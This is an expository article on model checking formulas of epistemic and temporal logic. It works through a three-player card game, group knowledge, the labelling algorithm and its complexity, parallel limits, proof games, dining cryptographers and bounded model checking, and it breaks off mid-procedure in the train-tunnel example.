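# Model checking what agents know: epistemic and modal logic, and the cost of the check

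## What does it mean to check what agents know?

Epistemic logic is the branch of logic that deals with what agents know, what they don't know, and what they know about each other's knowledge. An agent can be anything that has some of the information but not all of it, such as a card player, a process on a network or a robot with one sensor. Epistemic logic expresses claims about knowledge as formulas. If p stands for a basic fact, K_a p means "agent a knows that p". The operators nest, so K_a ¬K_b p means "a knows that b does not know p" (¬ is "not"). In model checking, someone describes a situation as a mathematical structure, called the model, and a program works out whether a given formula holds in it.

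Nesting arises as soon as agents send messages. *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief* (van Ditmarsch, Halpern and colleagues, 2015) gives an example in which Ann emails Bob the date of a dinner, a fact written m. Bob reads the email, so he knows m and knows that Ann knows it: K_b m ∧ K_b K_a m, with ∧ for "and". Ann doesn't know whether he has read it, so K_a K_b m is false. Bob replies, Ann reads the reply, and K_a K_b K_a m becomes true. But Bob doesn't know whether she has read his reply, so K_b K_a K_b K_a m is false. Each further email adds a level of knowledge and leaves the next one missing, whereas a phone call would give them all the levels at once.

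The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) dates the formal study of claims about knowledge to work by Georg Henrik von Wright in 1951, and their standard interpretation to Jaakko Hintikka's book *Knowledge and Belief* (1962). Hintikka proposed that an agent knows something when their information rules out every possibility in which it is false. Saul Kripke's work of the early 1960s on modal logic, the general logic of "necessarily" and "possibly", gave the field the kind of model it still uses. Robert Moore brought formal treatments of knowledge into artificial intelligence in 1977, mainly for reasoning about action. Computer scientists and economists now commonly treat ignorance as being unable to tell two situations apart, an interpretation that goes back at least to a 1984 paper by Lehmann. A regular conference on reasoning about knowledge began in 1986. By then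 interest had moved from single agents to groups, and in 1995 computer scientists published two textbooks on the subject, one by Fagin, Halpern, Moses and Vardi and one by Meyer and van der Hoek.

### Worlds, and what an agent cannot tell apart

The running example is a card game with three players, a, b and c, and three cards, numbered 1, 2 and 3. Each player gets one card and sees only that card. The basic facts are statements such as "a holds card 1", written a1. A world is one complete way things could be, with every basic fact either true or false. The cards can be dealt in six ways, so there are six worlds: 123, 132, 213, 231, 312 and 321, where 231 is the deal in which a holds 2, b holds 3 and c holds 1.

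A player who sees only their own card cannot tell apart the two deals in which they hold it, so each player has three pairs of indistinguishable worlds.

| Player | Holding card 1 | Holding card 2 | Holding card 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 123 and 132 | 213 and 231 | 312 and 321 |
| b | 213 and 312 | 123 and 321 | 132 and 231 |
| c | 231 and 321 | 132 and 312 | 123 and 213 |

Each world is also indistinguishable from itself for every agent. A Kripke model is a set of worlds, together with the facts true in each and one indistinguishability relation per agent. Van Ditmarsch (2000), in *Axioms for card games*, studied this particular model with coloured cards in place of numbers and named it "hexa".

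The truth of a formula depends on the model and on the world where one evaluates it. The definition works upwards from the smallest parts of the formula:

- A basic fact p holds at a world w if p is among the facts true at w.
- ¬φ holds at w if φ does not, and φ ∧ ψ holds at w if both φ and ψ do. "Or" (∨) and "if … then" (→) are abbreviations built from these two.
- K_a φ holds at w if φ holds at every world that a cannot tell from w.
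- M_a φ, "a considers φ possible", holds at w if φ holds at one or more of the worlds that a cannot tell from w.

M_a is the possibility operator, the dual of K_a. M_a φ means that agent a considers φ possible, which is the same as a not knowing that φ is false. Each operator can therefore be defined from the other, and M_a φ is short for ¬K_a ¬φ.

Suppose the actual deal is 123. Agent a, who holds 1, cannot rule out 123, where b holds 2, or 132, where b holds 3. So K_a (b2 ∨ b3), "a knows that b holds 2 or 3", is true, but K_a b2 is false because b holds 3 at 132. The formula K_a ¬K_b a1 has one operator inside another and means "a knows that b does not know that a holds 1". Checking it requires looking at both of a's worlds. At 123, b cannot rule out 321, where a holds 3. At 132, b cannot rule out 231, where a holds 2. So b does not know a1 at either world, and the formula is true.

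The check passed through 231, although a is looking at card 1 and so knows that 231 is not the actual world. The model has to include 231 because a thinks b might be holding card 3, and if b held card 3, b would consider 231 possible. The textbook chapter *A Model for Knowledge*, by Fagin, Halpern, Moses and Vardi, makes the same point with a two-player version of the game. The basic facts also don't always determine which world one is in. In an example from van Ditmarsch and colleagues, Bob is running late for an interview and asks a friend to warn Alice. The model needs two worlds in which Alice is on time and Bob is late, one where Alice has heard and one where she hasn't, and these worlds differ only in their links.

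The relations in the card game are equivalence relations, meaning that each world links to itself, links run both ways, and if u links to v and v to w, then u links to w. It follows that whatever an agent knows is true, that an agent who knows something knows that they know it, and that an agent who doesn't know something knows that they don't. Philosophers have doubts about the last two. The chapter *Epistemic Logic* in the textbook *Logic 2: Modal Logic* argues that links need not run both ways. A brain in a vat that falsely believes it has hands cannot rule out the ordinary world, but if we really know that we have hands, we can rule out the vat. The chapter also reviews an argument that links need not chain, which holds that knowing p requires that one could not easily have been wrong. A possibility near to a nearby possibility may not itself be near, so one could know p without knowing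 that one knows it.

How much this matters depends on what K_a is meant to capture. If it is the ordinary word "know", the objections are serious. If K_a φ means that φ follows from the information a has, then two worlds are linked exactly when a has the same information in both, so the link is an equivalence relation, as *A Model for Knowledge* points out. The second reading fits card games and network protocols well, because the designer fixes what each agent sees. But it treats every agent as a perfect reasoner who knows all the consequences of their information, which is a problem for agents with limited powers of reasoning.

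### Groups

Three further operators describe what a group G knows between them.

- E_G φ, "everyone in G knows φ", holds at w if φ holds at every world that at least one member of G cannot tell from w.
- D_G φ, "φ is distributed knowledge in G", holds at w if φ holds at every world that no member of G can tell from w.
- C_G φ, "φ is common knowledge in G", holds at w if φ holds at every world that one can reach from w by following one or more links, each belonging to some member of G.

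When the deal in the card game is 123, a cannot rule out 132 and b cannot rule out 321, but 123 is the only deal that both consider possible. So a and b have distributed knowledge of the deal, and they would know it if they showed each other their cards. Distributed knowledge is not quite the same as what a group would know if its members talked, though it is usually explained that way. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues give two models in which a and b individually know exactly the same formulas, yet p is distributed knowledge in only one of them. Nothing a and b could tell each other in the language of the logic would let them learn p.

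Common knowledge is much stronger than everyone knowing. Let q be the statement "the deal is not 231". At 123, a holds 1, b holds 2 and c holds 3. Each agent can exclude 231 from their own card, so everyone knows q. But a cannot rule out 132, and at 132 b cannot rule out 231, so a does not know that b knows q. Every world is within two links of 123, so the only facts about the deal that are common knowledge are those true in all six worlds, such as that a holds one of the three cards.

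C_G φ means that everyone in the group G knows φ, everyone in G knows that everyone in G knows it, and so on without end. A small uncertainty about timing can prevent this. Suppose everyone knows that a message arrives either immediately or one second after it is sent. A receiver who gets it at noon considers it possible that it was sent one second before noon. If it was sent then, the sender considered it possible that it arrived at once, and a receiver who got it at that moment would have considered it possible that it was sent two seconds before noon. The same reasoning can be repeated indefinitely, so there is no time t for which it is common knowledge that the message was sent after t.

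Chains like this one also show that C lets the language express something that K_a and K_b cannot. Suppose two chains of worlds have links alternating between a and b, and p is false everywhere except at the far end of one chain. At the first world, the truth of a formula with K_a and K_b nested five deep depends only on worlds within five links, so the formula cannot distinguish the chains if they are longer than that. The formula "it is common knowledge that ¬p" distinguishes them at any length. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues use this argument to prove that no formula with only K operators, however deeply nested, is equivalent to a common-knowledge formula.

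### Adding time

To describe what agents will come to know, our model of the card game still needs transitions, the steps by which the system moves from one state to the next. ("State" is the usual word for a world once there are transitions.) Suppose that at every tick of a clock, a either waits or turns their card face up, and that once turned, the card stays face up. The model now has twelve states, the six deals with a's card hidden and the same six with it showing. While the card is hidden, the links are those in the table. Once it is showing, b and c can work out the deal, but a has learned nothing and still can't tell which of two deals is the real one.

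The temporal operators apply to a path, an endless sequence of states in which a transition leads from each to the next. In the notation of Jamroga and Penczek, in *Specification and Verification of Multi-Agent Systems*, there are these basic ones:

- X φ, "next φ", holds on a path if φ holds from its second state on, that is, one step later.
- φ U ψ, "φ until ψ", holds if ψ comes true now or at some later point, and φ holds at every point before that.
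- G φ, "always φ", holds if φ holds now and at every later point.

"Eventually φ", or F φ, abbreviates "true until φ". Since several paths may leave one state, a claim must also specify whether it covers every path or only some. Jamroga and Penczek describe two logics that combine these temporal claims with knowledge. In LTLK (linear temporal logic with knowledge), a formula is checked on all paths from the state, while CTLK (computation tree logic with knowledge) attaches "on every path" or "on some path" to each temporal operator separately.

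Suppose the deal is 123 and a's card is hidden. On some path K_b a1 holds in the next state, because a may turn the card over immediately. It is false that on every path b eventually knows a1, because a may wait forever. The formula "b does not know a1 until a's card is showing" also fails on the path where a never moves, because an until-formula requires its second part to become true at some point. A knowledge operator can also enclose a temporal formula. For example, K_a (on some path, next, K_b a1) holds, because in both deals that a considers possible, a holds card 1 and could show it.

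In Jamroga and Penczek's own example, two robots push a carriage between three positions. The first robot sees only the colour of the floor, and the second sees only its texture. Positions 0 and 2 look alike to the first robot. At position 0 it doesn't know where the carriage is, but it knows that the carriage can eventually get to position 2. It may also know the carriage's exact position in the next state. In both examples the links depend only on the current state. Agents who remember everything they have observed need a different definition, which can make checking take far more computation.

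### Depth, and three different questions

The modal depth of a formula is the largest number of modal operators, such as knowledge operators, nested inside one another in it. A basic fact has depth 0, negation leaves the depth unchanged, a conjunction has the depth of its deeper half, and putting an operator in front adds 1. Both K_a (q ∧ K_b p) and K_a q ∧ K_b p have five symbols, not counting brackets, but the first has depth 2 and the second depth 1. When the only operators are knowledge operators, the depth limits how many links away from the starting world a check may have to go. In the card game, checking a formula of depth 1 at 123 can involve 132, 213 and 321, and checking one of depth 2 can involve all six worlds in the model.

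With a single agent and an equivalence relation, nesting knowledge operators adds no expressive power. K_a K_a φ is equivalent to K_a φ, K_a ¬K_a φ is equivalent to ¬K_a φ, and a few similar rules reduce any formula to depth 1. Depth starts to matter when the operators switch between agents.

A formula's depth also differs from its length. Each E ("a and b both know") added to the front of a formula adds a fixed number of symbols. Writing the same claim with K_a and K_b instead at least doubles the length at each level, so the formula has length 2^n or more by level n. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues report that no shorter formula without E is equivalent. This affects any statement about cost, because cost is measured relative to the length of the input.

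One can ask three things about a formula, and it is easy to run them together.

- Is it true here, at this world of this model? This is the model checking problem.
- Is it true somewhere, at some world of some model? If so, it is satisfiable.
- Is it true everywhere, at every world of every model? If so, it is valid.

A formula φ is valid exactly when ¬φ is not satisfiable. A countermodel, which is a model with a world where φ is false, shows that φ is not valid. In the card game, K_a (b2 ∨ b3) is true at 123 but false at 213, where a holds 2 and b holds 1. The formula a1 → K_a a1, "if a holds card 1 then a knows it", is true at all six worlds, but it isn't valid. In van Ditmarsch's countermodel, the cards have been dealt face down, nobody has looked, and no player can tell any of the six deals from any other. The formula K_a a1 → a1 is true at every world of every model in which each world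 has a link to itself.

To show that hexa is the right model of the game, van Ditmarsch first wrote down what is common knowledge among the players. The deal is one of the six, each player knows their own card, and no player knows anyone else's. He then proved that every model in which these conditions are common knowledge is equivalent to hexa, in the sense that matching worlds satisfy the same formulas about individual and common knowledge. Without the third condition, for instance, the model in which one player has shown another their card would also qualify.

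Model checking is the easiest of these questions to state and usually takes the least computation to answer, because the model is given. The other two questions range over infinitely many models.

### Measures of cost

Complexity theory sorts problems by how fast the time or memory they need grows with the size of the input. For model checking, the input is the formula and the model. The model's size is the number of its worlds plus the number of its links.

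- P is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input size.
- NP is the class of problems where a "yes" answer has a short proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time, as with a formula of ordinary logic and an assignment of true and false that satisfies it.
- PSPACE is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.
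- EXPSPACE allows an exponential amount of memory, on the order of 2 to a power of the input size.
- A tower of exponentials is 2 to the power 2 to the power 2 and so on, with the number of levels as its height: height 4 gives 65,536, and height 5 gives a number with 19,729 digits.

Each of the four classes contains the ones before it. EXPTIME, the class of problems solvable in exponential time, lies between PSPACE and EXPSPACE. Theorems show that P is smaller than EXPTIME and that PSPACE is smaller than EXPSPACE. Nobody has proved that P differs from NP, or even from PSPACE, though nearly everyone in the field expects that it does. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as everything else in it. A PSPACE-complete problem can therefore be solved with polynomial memory, and a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in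 PSPACE. Jamroga and Penczek caution that these classifications concern the hardest inputs of each size and leave out constant factors. A problem classified as hard can still have many easy instances, and a problem in P can be infeasible to solve when the model has too many worlds.

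## How does a computer check a formula, and does depth make it slow?

A person checking K_a ¬K_b a1 by hand at the deal 123 starts there and follows a's links and then b's. The standard program instead starts with the smallest part of the formula, finds every world where that part holds, and uses the result to settle the next larger part. The method comes from the verification of concurrent programs. Bulling, Dix and Jamroga, in *Model Checking Logics of Strategic Ability*, credit the invention of model checking to Clarke and Emerson and to Queille and Sifakis in the 1980s.

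A subformula is any part of a formula that is itself a formula. The labelling algorithm goes like this:

1. List the subformulas so that each one comes after its own parts.
2. Take them in that order, and mark the worlds where each one holds.
3. Look up whether the world in question carries the mark for the whole formula.

The computer marks worlds by following the definition of truth. It reads the marks for basic facts off the model. It marks a world with ¬ψ if the world lacks the mark for ψ, and with ψ ∧ χ if the world has the marks for both ψ and χ. It marks a world with K_a ψ if every world that agent a cannot tell apart from it has the mark for ψ.

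In the card game, the marks for K_a ¬K_b a1 come out as follows.

| Subformula | Meaning | Marked worlds |
|---|---|---|
| a1 | a holds card 1 | 123, 132 |
| K_b a1 | b knows that a holds 1 | none |
| ¬K_b a1 | b does not know that a holds 1 | all six |
| K_a ¬K_b a1 | a knows that b does not know it | all six |

The second row depends on the three pairs of worlds that b cannot tell apart: 213 and 312, 123 and 321, 132 and 231. No pair has the mark for a1 at both worlds, so b never knows that a holds card 1. The other rows follow immediately.

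The formula K_a ¬K_b ¬a1, "a knows that b considers it possible that a holds card 1", gives a less uniform result. The program can reuse the marks for a1.

| Subformula | Meaning | Marked worlds |
|---|---|---|
| ¬a1 | a does not hold 1 | 213, 231, 312, 321 |
| K_b ¬a1 | b knows that a does not hold 1 | 213, 312 |
| ¬K_b ¬a1 | b considers it possible that a holds 1 | 123, 132, 231, 321 |
| K_a ¬K_b ¬a1 | a knows that b considers it possible | 123, 132 |

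So the formula is true exactly when a holds card 1. If a holds card 2, then as far as a knows, b might have card 1, and in that case b would know that a doesn't have it.

### The running time

To mark the worlds where a basic fact, a negation or a conjunction is true, the program checks each world once. For K_a ψ, it can start with every world marked for K_a ψ, then go through a's links one by one, removing the mark from w whenever a link leads from w to a world not marked for ψ. This takes one step per world and one per a-link. The number of steps for each subformula is therefore at most proportional to the size of the model. A formula has at most as many subformulas as symbols, so the total is at most proportional to the length of the formula times the size of the model.

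In the card game each agent has 12 links, counting both directions and the link from each world to itself. Checking K_a ¬K_b a1 takes 6 steps for a1, 18 for K_b, 6 for the negation and 18 for K_a, or 48 in total. The program finds the answer at all six worlds, not only at 123. Jamroga and Penczek call this global model checking, while local model checking finds the answer at one world. They note that the two have the same complexity for logics like these.

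Depth affects this bound only through the formula's length. Putting one more operator in front of a formula adds one subformula, and so one more pass. K_a (q ∧ K_b p) has depth 2 and K_a q ∧ K_b p has depth 1, but both need five passes.

However, a program that applies the definition of truth directly can be very slow on deep formulas. For example, suppose the formula is K_a K_b K_a K_b … p, with d operators. To check it at 123, the program checks the rest of the formula at both worlds that a considers possible, then checks what remains at both of b's worlds for each of these, and so on. If the formula is true, the program can never stop early, so it checks p a total of 2^d times, which is 1,048,576 times at depth 20. But at that depth the formula has only 21 subformulas, and there are only six worlds, so there are only 126 different checks to make, and the program repeats most of them many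 times. The labelling algorithm marks p and then makes 20 passes over the six worlds.

The same problem appears in published pseudocode. Liang and Wáng (2025), in *Epistemic Skills Reasoning about Knowledge and Oblivion*, write the rule for K_a ψ as two nested loops over worlds, with a call for the set of ψ-worlds inside the inner loop. If run as written, the pseudocode recomputes this set many times at every level of nesting in the formula. Their estimate of the running time assumes that the program computes the set once and stores it, and the polynomial bound depends on that assumption.

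Storing the marks also avoids rechecking repeated subformulas. A formula that nests "everyone knows" 20 levels deep has more than a million symbols when written out with K_a and K_b, but most of them are repetitions. Each level adds only three new subformulas, K_a ψ, K_b ψ and their conjunction, where ψ is the formula from the level below. That makes 61 subformulas at level 20, including the basic fact, so a program that stores each distinct subformula only once needs 61 passes.

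The direct method's one advantage is that it uses less memory. It stores one world per level of nesting, while the labelling algorithm keeps a mark for every world. The difference is unimportant for six worlds but matters when the model is too large to list.

### Groups

Checking "everyone in G knows ψ" takes one pass along the links of all the members of G. Distributed knowledge takes one pass along the links that all the members share. Common knowledge, C_G ψ, means that everyone in G knows ψ, everyone in G knows that everyone in G knows ψ, and so on without end. In a finite model, a program can check this with a search, because C_G ψ fails at a world exactly when some chain of links belonging to members of G leads from there to a world where ψ is false. The program marks the worlds where ψ is false, then repeatedly marks every world that a member's link connects to a marked world, until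 there are no more to mark. C_G ψ holds at the unmarked worlds.

Suppose q is "the deal is not 231" and the group is a and b. The search starts with 231. It adds 213, which a cannot tell from 231, and 132, which b cannot tell from 231. The next round adds 312 and 123, and the one after that adds 321. All six worlds are now marked, so q is not common knowledge between a and b at any of them.

If the program follows the links from each world only once, when that world is first marked, the search takes about as long as one K pass. In a model with N worlds, every reachable world is at most N − 1 links away, so C_G ψ is true at the same worlds as "everyone knows" nested N − 1 deep. In the card game, three levels are enough for a and b, because their links join the six deals in a ring and no deal is more than three links from another. This is consistent with the theorem that no formula built from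 K operators is equivalent to common knowledge in all models, because the depth needed grows with the size of the model.

Liang and Wáng prove the polynomial bound for all these operators together, in a more general kind of model. Each agent has a set of skills, and each pair of worlds has a label listing the skills that fail to tell the two apart. An agent cannot distinguish two worlds if the label includes all of the agent's skills. The card game fits this if the skills are "sees a's card", "sees b's card" and "sees c's card", so that the label on 123 and 132 is only "sees a's card". A group's distributed knowledge is what its members would know by pooling their skills. The framework also has an operator for what Liang and Wáng call field knowledge, which is what follows from the skills that all members have in common. Agents a and b have no skill in common, so their field knowledge covers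 only what is true in all six deals.

Their bound for individual knowledge is the fifth power of the input size. For common knowledge, their procedure joins chains of links two at a time until no new chains appear, which can take on the order of |φ|³ · |W|⁵ steps, where |φ| is the length of the formula and |W| the number of worlds. This bound is polynomial, so the problem is in P. But with a thousand worlds |W|⁵ is 10^15, while the search described above needs only one pass over the links.

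### Time

Marking states also works for temporal formulas, provided each temporal operator is paired with "on some path" or "on every path", as in CTLK. To find where "on some path, φ until ψ" holds, the program marks the states where ψ holds, then repeatedly adds any state where φ holds and from which some transition leads to a marked state. It stops when a round adds nothing, and the marked set is then called a fixed point because applying the rule again doesn't change it. For "on some path, always φ", the program starts with all the states where φ holds and repeatedly removes any state with no transition to a remaining state.

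In the twelve-state card game, a may wait or turn a card face up. K_b a1 holds at two states, 123 and 132, both with the card showing. To check "on some path, b eventually knows a1", the program starts with these two states and adds the two that lead to them, 123 and 132 with the card hidden. No other state has a transition into this set, so the formula holds at four states.

"On every path, b eventually knows a1" fails at any state where some path avoids K_b a1 forever. Ten states lack the mark for K_b a1, and the check removes none of them because each has a transition to itself. The formula therefore holds only at the two states where b already knows a1. Putting a knowledge operator in front of either formula adds one more pass, which uses these marks like any others.

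According to Bulling and colleagues, this takes time proportional to the number of transitions times the length of the formula for CTL, the branching-time logic without knowledge operators. (Jamroga and Penczek give the same bound but count states as well as transitions. Every state has at least one transition out of it, so the two counts differ by a factor of two at most.)

The algorithm also extends to alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), which describes what agents can bring about. Only the backward step changes. The program now marks a state if a team has a joint move that leads to a marked state whatever the others do. In the two-robot example, Bulling and colleagues let each robot push or wait, and the carriage moves only if exactly one of them pushes. Suppose the first robot always knows the position and wants to keep the carriage away from position 1 forever. The program starts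 by marking positions 0 and 2. At 0 the robot can wait, and the carriage either stays or moves to 2. At 2 it can push, and the carriage either stays or moves to 0. Both positions keep their marks, so the robot can keep the carriage away from position 1. The program crosses each transition at most once per subformula, and the running time has the same form as before.

### Where one mark per world is not enough

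The method works only if every subformula is either true or false at each world, and each world can be settled independently of the choices made at others. Some logics break these conditions, and checking then takes more computation even for shallow formulas.

For example, if the first robot can't tell positions 0 and 2 apart, it can't wait at one and push at the other. The program can therefore no longer treat the two states separately, and in this case the robot has no strategy that works.

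Linear-time logic does not meet the other condition. In "always eventually p", checked on all paths, the part "eventually p" has no truth value at a state, because it may hold on one path from there and fail on another. The usual method builds an automaton, a finite machine that accepts exactly the paths on which the formula is false, and searches the model for a path that the automaton accepts. The automaton can be exponentially larger than the formula, so the time is still proportional to the size of the model but exponential in the length of the formula. The problem is PSPACE-complete. Marking states is still useful for the outer parts of a formula. In CTL*, where temporal operators and "on some path" can be nested freely, the program runs the linear-time method on an innermost "on some path" formula, records the result as a new basic fact, and moves outwards. Each such layer requires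 one more run.

The class Δ₂ᵖ lies between P and PSPACE and contains the problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve if it can call a solver for NP problems. Model checking has this complexity when CTL is extended to combine several temporal claims about the same path, as in "on some path, always p and eventually q". It also has this complexity for a logic of knowing how, as opposed to knowing that something is the case. *The Model Checking Problem for Distributed Knowing How is Δ₂ᵖ-Complete* (2026) proves this for the know-how of a group.

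Liang and Wáng's framework has a similar jump in complexity within a single paper. They add operators that change an agent's skills, for example "after a gains skill s, φ holds". Model checking stays in P, because each such operator changes the model in one definite way and the program goes on marking in the changed model. When they also add "whatever skills a gains, φ holds", the problem becomes PSPACE-complete. A single subformula may then need a separate set of marks for every possible set of skills, and nesting these operators multiplies the cases. The hardness proof encodes a game in which two players take turns moving along unused edges of a graph, and whoever cannot move loses.

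### Many processors

On a single processor, each nested knowledge operator adds one pass. Depth is more of a problem with many processors. They can share the work of a single K pass, since each world's mark depends only on the marks from the previous pass, and with enough processors the pass takes time proportional to the logarithm of the model's size. But the pass for an outer operator has to wait for the pass inside it, so twenty nested operators take twenty rounds, however many processors there are.

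A cleverer algorithm probably can't avoid the waiting in general. The class NC contains the problems that a parallel computer with polynomially many processors can solve in time bounded by a fixed power of the logarithm of the input size. Beyersdorff, Meier and colleagues (2011), in *Model Checking CTL is Almost Always Inherently Sequential*, explain that a P-complete problem has no such algorithm unless P = NC, and most complexity theorists expect the two classes to differ. Jamroga and Penczek list model checking as P-complete for both CTL and epistemic logic. Whether P = NC is a long-standing open question. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a large set of results produced by an unreleased OpenAI model, has no entry on it in its list of complexity results from October 2026.

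The proof of P-completeness shows what makes the problem hard to parallelise. Suppose two players take turns moving on a finite graph. The formula "some next state is such that at every next state … the first player has won", with n operators, is true at the start exactly if the first player can force a win in n moves. Labelling the formula works the game out backwards from the final positions. Beyersdorff and colleagues use a machine whose steps alternate between "some choice must succeed" and "every choice must succeed", which can solve every problem in P with only logarithmic memory. The machine's configurations become the states of the model, its steps become the transitions, and the formula has one operator per step. The number of steps, and therefore the formula's depth, grows with the size of the machine's input.

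If a formula's depth stays below a fixed limit, the check takes a fixed number of passes, each of them fast in parallel. This includes the passes for common knowledge and "until", which work out which states can reach which others, a problem with fast parallel algorithms. Beyersdorff and colleagues conclude that parallelism is unlikely to bring a significant speed-up, but only when running time is measured against the size of both the formula and the model. Parallelism can help more when checking a short formula on a huge model.

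They also worked out what happens when one restricts the operators and leaves depth unlimited. If negation may appear anywhere, a single temporal operator is enough to make the problem P-complete. With no temporal operators, the problem is evaluating a formula of ordinary logic, which is easy in parallel. If no temporal operator stands inside a negation, the difficulty depends on which operators the formula uses. With only "on some path, next" and "on some path, eventually", or only "on every path, next" and "on every path, always", the problem is in the class LOGCFL, so a parallel computer can solve it in time proportional to the square of the logarithm of the input size. Every other choice of operators leaves it P-complete. "On some path, always" is enough by itself because it requires some path on which every state satisfies the condition, and so combines "some" and "every".

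The algorithm for the easy cases guesses one next state for each "some" operator and handles each subformula at most once. It works equally well when a step follows an agent's link instead of a transition. So a formula built with K operators alone, with negation only on basic facts, is easy to check in parallel at any depth, and so is one built with possibility operators alone. K_a ¬K_b a1 is in neither group because ¬K_b a1 is the same as M_b ¬a1, so the formula switches from "every" to "some". Long nests of "a knows that b doesn't know that c knows …" keep switching between the two, as the players do in the game.

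## How does showing that a formula holds differ from showing that it fails?

When the model is a list of worlds, a true formula and a false one take the same time to check. *Reasoning About Knowledge* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1995) describes a labelling algorithm that marks every world with either the subformula or its negation. The same pass finds where K_a p holds and where it fails, so once the program has processed K_a p, the formula is false at any world not labelled with it.

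The evidence needed to convince someone who doesn't trust the program depends on the answer. To show that K_a p is false, one can point to a single world that a considers possible and where p is false, but to show that it is true, one has to check that p holds in every world a considers possible. For M_a p it is the other way round, since one such world where p is true proves it, and refuting it requires checking that p is false in all of them.

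### A game over a formula

Logicians often describe evidence for or against a formula as a game. At a given world of the model, a verifier tries to show that the formula holds and a falsifier tries to show that it fails.

- At a basic fact the game ends. The verifier wins if the fact is true at the current world, and the falsifier wins if it isn't.
- At φ ∧ ψ the falsifier chooses which half to continue with. At φ ∨ ψ the verifier chooses.
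- At K_a φ the falsifier moves to any world that a cannot tell from the current one, and play continues there with φ.
- At M_a φ the verifier makes that move.
- At ¬φ the players swap roles and continue with φ.

Each move shortens the formula, so the game always ends, and it has no draws. One player must therefore have a winning strategy, a plan that wins whatever the opponent does. The formula is true at the starting world if the verifier has this strategy, and false if the falsifier does. A strategy needs only one move for each of the player's own turns but must cover every move the opponent might make, so it branches only at the opponent's turns.

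The formula K_a ¬K_b a1 means "a knows that b does not know that a holds card 1". In the game at the deal 123, the falsifier starts by choosing 123 or 132. The players then swap roles at the negation, so the original verifier now attacks K_b a1 by choosing a world that b considers possible. The original verifier replies to 123 with 321 and to 132 with 231. Agent a doesn't hold card 1 in either reply, so the original verifier wins with a strategy that consists of just these two replies.

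In K_a K_b K_c p, the falsifier makes all three moves. Let p be "a does not hold card 3". The path 123, 132, 231, 321 is enough to refute the formula at 123. Agent a holds card 1 in the first two deals, b holds card 3 in the second and third, and c holds card 1 in the last two. At 321, a holds card 3, so p is false. Anyone can check this path against the table of links without looking at the rest of the model.

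Now let p be "a and b hold different cards", which makes the formula true. The verifier has no moves, so the proof has to cover every move the falsifier could make.

| After the step for | Branches of the tree | Worlds where play can be |
|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 123, 132 |
| b | 4 | 123, 132, 231, 321 |
| c | 8 | all six |

The tree has eight ends, but two of them repeat worlds that other branches reach. Each further operator doubles the tree, so it is more sensible to record the proof as the labelling algorithm's marks, with one set of worlds for each subformula. With d nested operators and N worlds, the refutation takes d steps and the proof takes at most N marks per operator. The difference is unimportant in a model with six worlds, but in a model with a trillion worlds a person can read the refutation and not the proof.

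Common knowledge follows the same pattern. To refute C_G p, it is enough to give one chain of links from the actual world to a world where p is false, as the chain 123, 132, 231 did for "the deal is not 231". To prove C_G p, one gives a set of worlds that includes the actual one, such that p is true in every world in the set and no link of any member of G leads out of it.

One can also write the tree as a formal proof, with rules such as "from p at 123 and p at 132, conclude K_a p at 123". *A Proof Theory for Model Checking* (2017) bases model checking on the sequent calculus, a standard system of formal proof, so that checking a model becomes a search for a proof. According to the paper, rules that simply go through the cases only restate the definition of truth and may need infinitely many premises. To remedy this, it combines many small steps into larger rules.

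### Two runs that look alike

A designer usually wants a guarantee about every state a system can reach, such as "always, agent a knows p". *Model Checking Temporal Epistemic Logic* (Lomuscio and Penczek, 2015) describes such systems by giving each agent a local state, which contains all the information the agent has. A global state lists the local states of all the agents and of their environment, and agent a cannot tell two global states apart if a's local state is the same in both. A run is a path through the global states that starts at the initial one.

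A single run that reaches a state where p is false refutes "always p". Refuting "always, a knows p" may need a second run, because p may be true throughout the first. The second run must reach a state where p is false and agent a has the same local state as at some point in the first run.

David Chaum's dining cryptographers are a good example. Three cryptographers, a, b and c, have had dinner, and either one of them or the US National Security Agency has paid. They want to find out which without exposing a colleague who paid. Each pair of neighbours flips a coin that only those two can see. Each diner then announces whether the two coins they can see match, and a diner who has paid announces the opposite of what they see. An odd number of "different" announcements means one of the diners paid.

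| | One run | Another run |
|---|---|---|
| Payer | b | c |
| Coin between a and b | heads | heads |
| Coin between a and c | heads | heads |
| Coin between b and c | heads | tails |
| a announces | same | same |
| b announces | different | different |
| c announces | same | same |

Diner a sees the same first two coins and hears the same three announcements in both runs, so a does not know that b paid. The designer wants this knowledge claim to fail, because that keeps the payer anonymous. The specification also requires a to know that b or c paid, and proving this means checking every run that looks the same to a. There are only these two, because once we fix the payer, the announcements determine the hidden coin. With more diners, we can go round the table from a's own coin and work out each hidden coin in turn from the payer's identity and the announcements. With eight diners, seven runs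 therefore look alike to a, one for each possible payer. One run in which b didn't pay is enough to refute "a knows that b paid", but proving "a knows that one of the others paid" requires checking all seven.

Lomuscio and Penczek (2007), in *Symbolic Model Checking for Temporal-Epistemic Logics*, report that model checkers can verify the protocol for eight or more diners, with a state space of about 10^36 states. With eight diners, there are eight coins and nine possible payers, so the protocol can begin in only 2,304 ways, and each determines everything that follows. Nearly all of the 10^36 states must therefore be combinations of values that can never occur, which makes the problem easier than it looks from the size of the state space. According to the 2015 chapter, MCMAS, a model checker for knowledge and time, can normally handle around 10^12 reachable states, in which case the number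 of possible states can exceed 10^30.

### Searching k steps at a time

A refutation needs only a few runs, so a program can look for them directly without working out where every subformula holds. In bounded model checking, the program considers only runs of up to k steps and turns the search into a problem for a SAT solver, which looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a formula of ordinary logic.

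Lomuscio and Penczek explain the encoding with two trains that share a tunnel. Each train is away, waiting or in the tunnel, and a light is green or red. A waiting train can enter when the light is green. The light turns red when the train enters and green again when it leaves. Five true-or-false variables describe a state, two for each train and one for the light. A train's local state is only its own position.

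The claim "whenever train 1 is outside the tunnel, it knows that train 2 is not inside" is false. To show this, the program looks for a witness to its negation, "on some path, eventually, train 1 is outside and considers it possible that train 2 is inside".

1. It writes a formula for two paths of k steps, one for "eventually" and one for the possibility operator. Under this formula both paths start in the initial state, with both trains away and the light green, and each step must be a legal transition.
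2. It adds the condition that train 1 is outside at some state of one path, that train 2 is in the tunnel at some state of the other, and that train 1's variables have the same values in those two states.
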